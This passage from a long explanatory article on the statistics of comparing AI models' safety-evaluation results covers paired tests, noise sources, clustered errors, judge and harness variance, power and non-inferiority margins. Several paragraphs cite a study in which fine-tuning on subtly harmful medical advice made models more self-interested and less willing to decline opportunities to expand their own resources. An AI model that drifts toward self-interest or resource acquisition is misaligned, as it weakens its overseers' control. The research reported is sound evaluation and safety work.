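where precision is the share of a model's refusals that were justified and recall is the share of harmful requests that it refused. A single prompt has no F1 score, so there are no loss differentials for a paired z-test to average. A permutation test can still swap the answers prompt by prompt and recalculate both models' F1 scores over the whole suite. Mitra recommends permutation tests for complex metrics like this.

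Harm grades from 0 to 10 can be averaged, so a paired z-test is enough if the suite is large. For grades like these, Mitra suggests the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the rank totals of the differences favouring each model. This can be misleading about safety. Suppose a candidate's answers are 1 point less harmful than the reference's on 18 prompts and 10 points more harmful on two. Its total harm is 2 points higher, but the rank totals favour it by 171 to 39, because the ranks don't reflect how much worse the two bad answers are.

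A bootstrap produces a confidence interval by treating the suite as if it were the population. The analyst draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps both models' results, which preserves the pairing. The analyst repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and calculates the difference in failure rates for each sample. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval, which runs from 0 to 4.0 points in the example. The paired z-test's interval starts at 0.01 points, so the difference is statistically significant by the z-test but not by the bootstrap, even though the two lower limits are nearly equal.

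Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. A bootstrap also can't add information that a small suite lacks. If a model passes all 20 questions in a suite, it passes every question in every resample, so the bootstrap interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0%.

### Small suites and the normal approximation

The z-tests and the chi-squared test rely on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution, even if each value can only be 0 or 1. Miller recommends using the theorem to calculate standard errors for evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using it for small, specialised suites, where they find that it usually makes error bars much too narrow. Such suites are common because expert questions are expensive.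 One set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million to produce.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, for which they knew the true values. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and checked how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also missed it too often. In simulated comparisons of two models on the same questions, the paired normal and bootstrap intervals missed the true difference too often when there were few questions.

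The normal approximation can give an interval that includes impossible values. If a model fails 2 of 50 prompts, the normal interval for its failure rate runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, avoids this by calculating a separate standard error for each possible failure rate. It includes every rate within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed 4%, which gives an interval from 1.1% to 13.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. It is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

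Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models on a small suite, which performed best in their paired simulations. Part of its advantage arose because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals for a single small suite became too wide, although they generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal intervals. When both models had the same true accuracy, the Bayesian and paired normal intervals performed very similarly. Bowyer and colleagues did not include McNemar's exact test, which limits false alarms on small suites without a prior.

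Both sides accept the normal approximation for suites with thousands of questions. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new suite, but he also applies the approximation to a coding test with 164, where Bowyer and colleagues would advise against it. They warn in their title against using it with fewer than "a few hundred" questions, but deliberately avoid a fixed cut-off.

The number of discordant pairs is a better guide to the accuracy of the chi-squared p-value than the number of questions. The safety suite has 500 prompts but only 26 discordant pairs, and its chi-squared and exact p-values are 0.050 and 0.076. Kotawala reports a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 544 discordant pairs split 295 to 249. The p-values there are much closer, at 0.049 and 0.054. They still fall on opposite sides of 0.05, because even a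 good approximation can change whether a result counts as significant when it is that close to the threshold.

### What a Bayesian comparison reports

A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that the candidate is better, which a p-value does not. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rates before the test, and uses the results to update it to a posterior distribution. Bowyer and colleagues estimate the probability that one model is better by drawing thousands of pairs of accuracies from the posterior and counting how often that model's accuracy is higher.

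The example can be solved more simply using θ, the probability that a discordant pair favours the candidate. The candidate has the lower failure rate whenever θ is above one half. A uniform prior treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and combining it with the split of 18 to 8 gives a Beta(19, 9) posterior distribution. With this prior, there is a 97.4% probability that θ is above one half, and so that the candidate fails less often over the population of prompts. The remaining 2.6% is exactly half the mid-p value.

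The posterior also gives probabilities for the size of the improvement. With a uniform prior over the four cells of the original table, the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability) runs from about 0 to 4.1 points. There is about an 83% probability that the candidate is better by more than 1 point. Bowyer and colleagues consider it reasonable, and easier, to ignore the pairing in a Bayesian analysis, but doing so here would lower the probability that the candidate is better from 97% to about 92%.

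All these probabilities depend on the prior. A Beta prior has the same effect as adding imaginary discordant pairs to the real ones. A uniform prior adds one pair in favor of each model.

| Imaginary pairs favouring the candidate | Imaginary pairs favouring the reference | Probability that the candidate is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 93% |
| 50 | 50 | 81% |
| 15 | 5 | 99.9% |
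| 5 | 15 | 50% |

An analyst who expects any difference to be small might use the prior with 50 pairs on each side, and 26 new results would change that opinion only modestly. An analyst who had seen similar fine-tunes make models worse might start with 5 pairs against 15. Adding the new results gives 23 against 23, which would leave this analyst undecided.

None of these priors gives any probability to the models being exactly equal. Suppose another analyst gives equality a 50% chance beforehand and otherwise treats all values of θ as equally likely. The split of 18 to 8 is, on average, only 1.6 times as probable if the models differ as if they are equal. After the test, this analyst would still give equality a 39% chance and put the probability that the candidate is better at 60%. Exact equality is implausible for two separately trained models, but near-equality is plausible for a light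 fine-tune that leaves most answers unchanged.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend broad, uniform priors so that the analyst's expectations have little influence on the error bars. That is a sensible default for a developer with an interest in the outcome. If the developer also publishes the counts of 18 and 8, readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own.

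## Where the noise in an evaluation suite comes from

In the 500-prompt example, each model answered each prompt once. If the developer ran both models again on the same prompts, some of the 26 discordant pairs would disappear and new ones would appear. Two runs of the reference model would probably produce discordant pairs too, even though the model is equally safe in both. The paired z-test accounts for this randomness if the prompts are independent, because random answers add to the spread of the loss differentials. But the developer cannot tell from a single run how much of the noise comes from the choice of prompts and how much from the randomness of the answers, which matters because the two have different remedies.

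### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose one model always fails on the same 5% of prompts and never on the rest, while a second has a 5% chance of failing on any prompt. Each fails about 25 times in a run of 500 prompts, with a standard error of 0.97 percentage points on the failure rate, so their totals look the same. If the same prompts were run again, the first model would fail on exactly the same ones, while the second would fail on an almost entirely new set. Sending the same harmful prompt 20 times would give a 64% chance of at least one failure from the second model, whichever prompt it was, but retrying would never change the first model's result.

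The predictable model has only data noise, which is variation due to which questions happened to be in the suite. The erratic model has only prediction noise, which is variation due to a model giving different answers to the same question. Most models have both. If *p* is a model's probability of failing on a particular question, the law of total variance splits the variance of its loss *L* into two parts:

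Var(*L*) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)].

Var(*p*) is the data noise, and it is large when some questions are much harder than others. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the prediction noise, averaged over all the questions. If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times and the analyst averages the losses for each question, the standard error becomes

√((Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*K*) / *n*).

Sampling *K* answers per prompt divides only the prediction noise by *K*. Ten answers per prompt would reduce the erratic model's standard error from 0.97 points to 0.31 but leave the predictable model's unchanged.

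In an example from Miller, *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The data noise is 1/12 and the prediction noise is 1/6, for a total variance of 1/4. Averaging two answers to each question removes a third of this variance, and averaging four removes half. Even an unlimited number of answers would remove only two thirds, because the data noise would remain.

New questions reduce the standard error more than repeated answers do when both cost the same. In Miller's case, two answers to each of 500 questions give a standard error of 1.83 points, while one answer to each of 1,000 questions gives 1.58. Repeated answers are more useful when new questions are expensive, such as when experts have to write them. The analyst must average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. With ten answers per question in Miller's case, treating each answer as independent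 would make the standard error half as large as it should be.

For some multiple-choice tests, the analyst can remove the prediction noise entirely by reading the probability the model assigns to the correct option instead of having it choose one. Miller recommends this where possible, but it does not work when the model reasons before answering. It would also be little use for most safety prompts, because the judge needs a complete answer to decide whether the model has failed.

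### Why a lower temperature does not help

Developers can also make a model less random by lowering its sampling temperature, which controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because the variance may move from prediction noise to data noise. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty as before, a model at temperature zero always fails the questions with *p* above one half and always passes the rest. The prediction noise disappears, but the data noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature. The developer gains no precision, and can no longer improve it by averaging repeated answers, because they are all the same.

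A lower temperature can also change the score. In another of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero its average accuracy rises from 67% to 75%, even though the model is unchanged. Similarly, the erratic safety model might not fail at all at temperature zero, because a safe answer is the most likely response to every prompt. If the public used it at a higher temperature, the 5% failure rate would return.

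A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received different labels on different seeds, depending on the model. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to tiny differences in the arithmetic on graphics processors and to the judge's inconsistency. For one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes.

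The unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers to each prompt, the most common label applied to fewer than 16 of them for 89% of copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen's conclusion that testing each prompt once is unreliable holds if the developer wants to know how a model handles one particular prompt. But random changes in both directions do not bias an average over hundreds of prompts, and the ordinary standard error already includes them.

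### Noise in a comparison of two models

Pairing and averaging reduce different parts of the noise. If *p*<sub>R</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> are the reference's and the candidate's probabilities of failing on the same question, the variance of the loss differential is

Var(*p*<sub>R</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub>) + E[*p*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>)] + E[*p*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)].

When both models find the same questions hard, *p*<sub>R</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub> varies little from question to question, so pairing removes most of the data noise. Removing the prediction noise requires repeated answers to each question, because the randomness in one model's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's, and pairing cannot cancel it.

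Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both parts of the noise on real tests in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, first published in December 2025. Wang used question-level results from many models and compared every pair of models that took the same test, more than 100,000 pairs in total. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had around 1,000 answers from each model to each question, enough to separate the two parts accurately.

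On most of the tests, the standard error of a paired difference was close to the standard error of one model's score. An unpaired comparison of two similar models has a standard error √2 times as large. Wang explains the pattern by assuming that both models have the same probability of failing a given question, and that this probability varies across questions according to a Beta(*f*, 1 − *f*) distribution, where *f* is the average failure rate. Half of each model's variance is then data noise, which pairing removes. The other half is prediction noise, and the two models' halves add up to the variance of a single model.

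A reader who has only two published scores can use this rule to judge whether the gap between them might be luck. In the safety example, an average failure rate of 5% gives a standard error of 0.97 points, close to the 1.02 points calculated from all 500 differences. Wang found exceptions, including models that score near random guessing on multiple-choice tests.

Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The balance depended on temperature, as Miller's argument would suggest. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

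When prediction noise dominates, using pairing and repeated answers together can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang gives approximate figures for two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
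| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either method alone leaves much of the noise, so the smallest detectable difference falls only from 11 points to 8. Using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points without adding questions.

Wang used the same approach to compare two training runs that started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per task. Averaging the results from five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised this to 3.5.

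All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, such as mathematics and programming, so prediction noise may make up a different share of the variance on safety prompts. A model may refuse most harmful requests almost every time and respond inconsistently to only a few. In the 500-prompt example, five answers per prompt would reduce the standard error from 1.02 points to 0.69 if prediction noise made up two thirds of the variance, but only to 0.87 if it made up one third. The lead would probably change too, because it would be calculated from averages instead of single answers.

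A developer can measure the balance between data noise and prediction noise by running both models several times on each question. The average of five answers still contains a fifth of the prediction noise, so the developer has to subtract that remainder from the spread of the averages to avoid overstating the data noise. In a check on MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that skipping this subtraction made the estimate of the paired data noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

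### Questions that come in groups

Many suites contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or several versions of one harmful request. If a candidate model handles one question in a group better than the reference model does, it will probably handle the others better too. Related questions therefore provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and a standard error that assumes independence is too small.

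A clustered standard error allows for this. Miller's version for paired comparisons can be written as

SE = (1/*n*) √(Σ<sub>*c*</sub> [Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*d*<sub>*i*,*c*</sub> − *d̄*)]²),

where *d*<sub>*i*,*c*</sub> is the loss differential on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *d̄* is the average over all *n* questions. The analyst adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, squares each total and then adds the squares. If the deviations in a cluster are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

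Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem translated into ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
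| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The ratio for DROP means that it would take more than nine times as many questions to get the precision implied by the ordinary standard error, which ignores the clusters. These figures are for single models' scores. The correction may be smaller in a paired comparison, because a passage that is hard for both models raises both losses, and the effect cancels when the losses are subtracted.

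Suppose that the 500 safety prompts are really 100 scenarios, each written in five different ways. When all clusters have *m* questions and the correlation between differentials in the same cluster is ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The standard error rises from 1.02 points to 1.36, and the candidate's lead of 2 points is only 1.47 standard errors from zero. The p-value rises from 0.049 to about 0.14. The 500 prompts are worth only about 278 independent ones.

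*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports measured design effects for paraphrases. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. He tested whether they had become more self-interested, using 30 questions with six paraphrases each. The design effect rose steadily with the difference between the two versions being compared, from 0.9 when they differed by about 1 point to 3.0 when they differed by 43 points. A value of 1.8 may therefore be too high for models only 2 points apart, although Kaplan's results come from one small set of questions.

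Other tests need the same adjustment. In a permutation test, the analyst swaps the two models' names on all five paraphrases of a scenario together. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws whole scenarios instead of single prompts, as Kaplan did. Writing more paraphrases doesn't remove the problem. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of paraphrases of 100 scenarios would provide only as much information as 500 independent prompts.

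### Choices that a single run hides

More prompts and answers reduce the noise within one test set-up. But the developer also chose the judge, the wording of its instructions and the software that runs the models, and someone else could reasonably have chosen differently and got a different result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much these choices matter by varying several of them at once.

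One of his experiments uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit organisation MLCommons, which funded the work. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Another 16.7% came from disagreement between judges about particular answers, and 12.4% from the wording of the instructions affecting each judge's ratings differently. Wording effects common to all judges accounted for less than 0.5%.

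The usual standard error ignores most of this variation. In Messing's safety and political-ideology experiments, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one, so the corrected standard errors were roughly two to three times as large. Collecting more data makes the mismatch worse. If *V*<sub>Q</sub> is the variance due to questions and *V*<sub>J</sub> the variance due to judges, a test with *n* questions and *J* judges has a variance of roughly

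*V*<sub>Q</sub>/*n* + *V*<sub>J</sub>/*J*.

With one judge, adding questions doesn't change the last term. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When one AI judge with one set of instructions replaced the voters, the 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for that one judge and set of instructions.

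Messing's corrections for AILuminate apply to the average rating, not to the difference between two models. If the same strict judge rates both the reference and the candidate, much of the strictness cancels in the difference. A judge that is stricter with one model than the other still distorts the difference, and Messing's analysis does not measure this. Kaplan measured noise in differences and attributes only 2% to 16% of it to the judge. But he estimated the judge's share by having the same judge score the same answers twice, which captures that judge's inconsistency but not its disagreement with other judges.

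Using several judges is often worth the cost. Messing projects that three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error on AILuminate by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Running every combination in his experiment, with eight repetitions, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

The wording of the prompt can also affect scores, though sometimes only because of a mistake. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many of them gave long answers, which the software cut off. Scoring these answers as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because it no longer measured the same thing.

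For AI agents, the results also depend on the scaffolding, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and lets it work in repeated steps. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models using six harnesses. Some models suited a particular harness better than others did, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For two models tested with only one harness, it adds about 5 points of noise to the difference between their scores.

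The leaderboard's published error bars cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Those error bars clearly separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but no pair was clearly separated once Messing included the variation between tasks and harnesses. His wider intervals are appropriate for a claim about the models in general. A company that will use one particular harness can treat it as fixed, and should test both models with it.

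Hardware can add noise too. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy, even at temperature zero. Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different rented servers and got results up to about 3 points apart, which is more than the candidate's lead in the safety example. One of these gaps shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when he left out answers that took no clear position, so the server may not have been the main cause. Running both models on the same server during the same session is an easy precaution. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post on the ICLR conference website, identifies randomness in an agent's environment as another source of noise. For example, a website the agent needs may be slow during one run and not the next.

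Some settings change the result so much that an average over them would describe none of them, so a developer should report the result for each setting. Kaplan compared a model trained on 75% harmful medical advice with the same model trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the one with harmful training gave an acceptable answer to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points.

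Kaplan also used what he calls a null test, which compares a model with a second run of itself. The true difference is zero, so a good 95% interval should exclude zero only about 5% of the time. On the self-interest questions, the interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions. A developer can use the same test to find mistakes in calculating the standard error, such as ignoring clusters, but it can't reveal the effect of a judge, harness or server that stays the same in both runs.

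### Claims about training methods

Testing a claim about a training method requires repeated training runs, because a model can turn out better or worse by chance, for example because of the random starting values of its parameters or the order of its training data. Using more prompts or more answers per prompt cannot average out this variation.

Wang compares models trained in the same way with different random seeds. If the seeds made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than that on one question-answering test and lower on HellaSwag. Two models trained in the same way can have different failure rates, so the higher share does not necessarily mean that the paired test was wrong.

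*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compared five statistical tests by how often they found a difference between equally good training methods. It found that when each method can be run only once, McNemar's test was the only one with an acceptable rate of false alarms. This finding holds only if the noise from the test questions is large compared with the variation between training runs. With a very large set of questions, McNemar's test would detect even the small differences between two runs of the same method.

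Dietterich recommends the 5×2 cross-validation test if the researcher can run each method ten times. The researcher splits the data in half at random, trains each method on one half and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves. Repeating this with five random splits gives ten training runs per method, so the test measures how much the results depend on the training data.

Dietterich warns against a popular alternative, a paired *t* test on the results from many random splits into training and test data. It often finds differences that do not exist, because the training sets overlap and the results are not independent. For *J* splits, the ordinary test divides the variance by *J*, which is the same as multiplying it by 1/*J*. A common correction multiplies it by

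1/*J* + *n*<sub>test</sub>/*n*<sub>train</sub>

instead. With ten splits that each use 90% of the data for training, the corrected standard error is 1.45 times as large.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the sources of variation on five tasks, including image recognition and text classification. For each source, they trained each model 200 times, changing only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The model's random starting values usually caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the training data, or searching again for the best training settings, such as the learning rate, had about the same effect as changing the starting values.

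Researchers who repeat their training often change only the starting values, so the runs still share the same data and settings. If σ² is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average over *k* runs is

σ²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*)ρσ².

As *k* increases, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. In the earlier example of two safety-training recipes, averaging ten independent runs of each reduced the training variation from 1.4 points to 0.45. If the runs had a correlation of 0.3, it would fall only to 0.86.

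Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of noise as possible in every run. On one of their tasks, runs that varied only the starting values never gave a better estimate than two fully independent runs, however many were done, and on the other tasks they did worse. Varying everything except the search for training settings gave a much better estimate and used 1/51 of the compute needed to repeat that search for every run.

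They also suggest judging a method by how often one of its runs beats a run of the other method. In their simulations, they required this probability to be significantly above 50% and used 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. This test had a false alarm rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing a single run of each method, and accepting only a gap as large as a typical published improvement, had a false alarm rate of about 10% and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

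Those tasks are tiny compared with training a frontier language model, but Kaplan also measured how much the seed affected his fine-tunes. He repeated three of them with a new seed and compared each run with the same model trained on correct advice. One model, with reasoning switched on, scored 12.1 and 12.4 points lower on self-interest in its two runs with only harmful advice. The other model scored 30.6 and 25.3 points lower in its two runs. A 5-point difference between seeds hardly matters when the effect is that large, but it would hide a 2-point improvement from a new safety-training recipe.

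## What a non-significant difference shows

If the 500 safety prompts consist of 100 scenarios with five paraphrases each, the candidate's 2-point lead has a standard error of 1.36 points and a p-value of about 0.14. The developer can no longer claim an improvement, but also cannot claim that the models are equally safe. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the candidate may be slightly worse than the reference or much better.

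Mistaking "no significant difference" for "no difference" is more dangerous when the candidate is the worse model, because the result can then be read as permission to release it. If the candidate's true failure rate is 2 percentage points higher than the reference model's, the chance of missing that difference depends on the test suite.

| Suite | Standard error | Chance of "no significant difference" |
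|---|---|---|
| 500 independent prompts | 1.02 points | 50% |
| 100 scenarios, five paraphrases each | 1.36 points | 69% |
| 100 independent prompts | 2.27 points | 86% |

A noisier test suite makes it easier to report that nothing has changed. A developer who wanted that result could get it by writing fewer prompts or by ignoring that both models answered the same prompts.

One of Kaplan's comparisons shows how much a weak test can miss. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, on purely correct medical advice and then gave it 35 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 87% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant change. But with so few requests, the smallest change his comparisons could reliably detect was about 11 to 23 points. When he switched off the model's reasoning, the same fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate by 31 points. Kaplan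 had not planned this comparison and calls it exploratory.

### How many questions are enough

A developer can avoid this problem by working out the power of a test before running it. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>R</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>C</sub>²/*K*) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference the test should detect, α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and β is the accepted chance of missing the difference. With the usual values of 5% for α and 20% for β, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The middle bracket is the variance of the loss differential when each model answers every question *K* times. It adds the data noise that remains after pairing (ω²) to the two models' prediction noise (σ<sub>R</sub>² and σ<sub>C</sub>²).

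If prediction noise is zero and ω² is 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, which is Miller's figure. With the corrected ω² of 1/12, it takes 727.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a suite of a given size can detect with the chosen power. At 80% power, it is 2.8 standard errors. In another of Miller's cases, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points. Going beyond ten would help little, because the data noise alone keeps it above 6.6 points.

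For the safety prompts, the variance of the loss differential is 0.0516, so detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes

7.85 × 0.0516 / 0.02² ≈ 1,010 independent prompts.

With 500 independent prompts, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 4,000 independent prompts. If the 500 prompts are 100 scenarios with five paraphrases each, the minimum detectable effect is 3.8 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 365 scenarios.

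A safety team that wants a smaller risk of missing a deterioration needs more prompts. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,360 prompts for 90% power and about 1,680 for 95%.

The variance has to come from earlier results, a pilot test or an assumption. Card, Henderson and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). The analyst assumes a true difference between the models and a rate at which their results agree, generates thousands of simulated test sets and runs the planned significance test on each. The estimated power is the share of simulated test sets that show a significant difference in the assumed direction.

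Card and colleagues warn against calculating power after a test from the difference observed in it. This "observed power" only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, however good or bad the test was. The figure of 1,010 prompts in the example is therefore meant for planning a new test, when 2 points is considered the smallest difference worth detecting.

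Card and colleagues applied their method to GLUE, a collection of language tests popular at the time, and found that several of its test sets were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers were claiming. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases with 1,725 items, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.6 points, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6. On a much larger test with 390,965 items, the minimum detectable effect was 0.11 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.36. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. The models in that study are obsolete, but developers still compare models on suites of a few hundred questions.

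### Why weak tests exaggerate

A weak test can also mislead when it finds a significant difference, by exaggerating the size of that difference. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A sample of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of showing a significant preference, while a sample of 25 has only about a 30% chance. With 25 people, an exact test needs at least 18 votes for B, so every significant result in B's favour shows a preference of 72% or more, which is higher than the true 65%. With 100 people, 61 votes are enough, so significant results exaggerate the preference much less.

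In the 500-prompt suite, only a difference of about 2 points or more is significant. If the candidate's true advantage were 1 point, about one test in six would find a significant difference, and those differences would average 2.5 points. About 1% of the significant differences would favour the wrong model. Statisticians call an error in the size of a significant effect a Type M error and an error in its direction a Type S error. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives an example with very low power in which the significant estimates averaged about five times the true effect.

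Selecting the most striking result has a similar effect. In a small preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of a model's behaviour and found a drop of about 18 points in one of them, which measured whether the model declined opportunities to expand its own resources. When he tested that dimension again with new questions, the drop was 12 points. He had expected it to shrink somewhat because he had chosen the dimension for its large drop.

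A developer whose candidate model leads by 2 points with a p-value of 0.049 should expect a smaller lead in a repeat test, unless they had good reason beforehand to expect a large improvement. The best estimate of the true lead after one weak test may be well below the published figure.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Medical researchers often need to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one, so they cannot rely on a test that only detects differences. The British health-economics consultancy YHEC (2021) defines an equivalence trial as one designed to show that the difference between treatments is too small to matter clinically. A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that the new treatment is not worse by a clinically important amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

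The claims that a comparison of two AI models supports depend on where the confidence interval for their difference lies. The candidate is superior if the whole interval is above zero, non-inferior if it is above minus the non-inferiority margin, and equivalent if it is between minus and plus the equivalence margin. An interval can support more than one of these claims, or none. The following table applies a non-inferiority margin of 1 point and an equivalence margin of 2 points to four possible results.

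| Result | 95% interval | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 independent prompts, split 18 to 8 | 0.01 to 3.99 | yes | yes | no |
| The same split, 100 scenarios | −0.7 to 4.7 | no | yes | no |
| 100 independent prompts, split 3 to 3 | −4.8 to 4.8 | no | no | no |
| 10,000 independent prompts, split 235 to 285 | −0.9 to −0.1 | no | yes | yes |

The models in the third row have identical failure rates, but the test is too small to support any claim. In the last row, the candidate is significantly worse than the reference, yet it is also non-inferior and equivalent, because the test is precise enough to show that it is worse by less than 1 point.

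A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, because its null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse by at least the margin, and the developer has to provide evidence against that. The observed lead of 2 points is 3 points above the −1 limit. That is 2.2 clustered standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Noise now counts against the developer, since a smaller suite would have a wider interval that might extend below −1.

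The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies within the margin. In the clustered example, the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points, so it does not show equivalence within 2 points. No result from that suite could have done so, because the interval is wider than the permitted 4-point range. The choice of interval can also change whether the candidate passes a non-inferiority test. With a margin of half a point, it would pass using the 90% interval but fail using the 95% interval, so the developer should choose the interval before seeing the results.

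Equivalence and non-inferiority tests often need more prompts than developers expect. If two models are equally good and disagree on 5.2% of prompts, a test with 500 independent prompts has only a 25% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 2 percentage points. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,110 prompts. An 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at a margin of 1 percentage point, using the 95% interval, takes about 4,100.

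For a new release, non-inferiority is usually the more relevant claim, since it is fine for the candidate to be much safer. Equivalence is more useful for a change that should not affect the model's behaviour, such as compressing the model to reduce running costs.

### Choosing the margin

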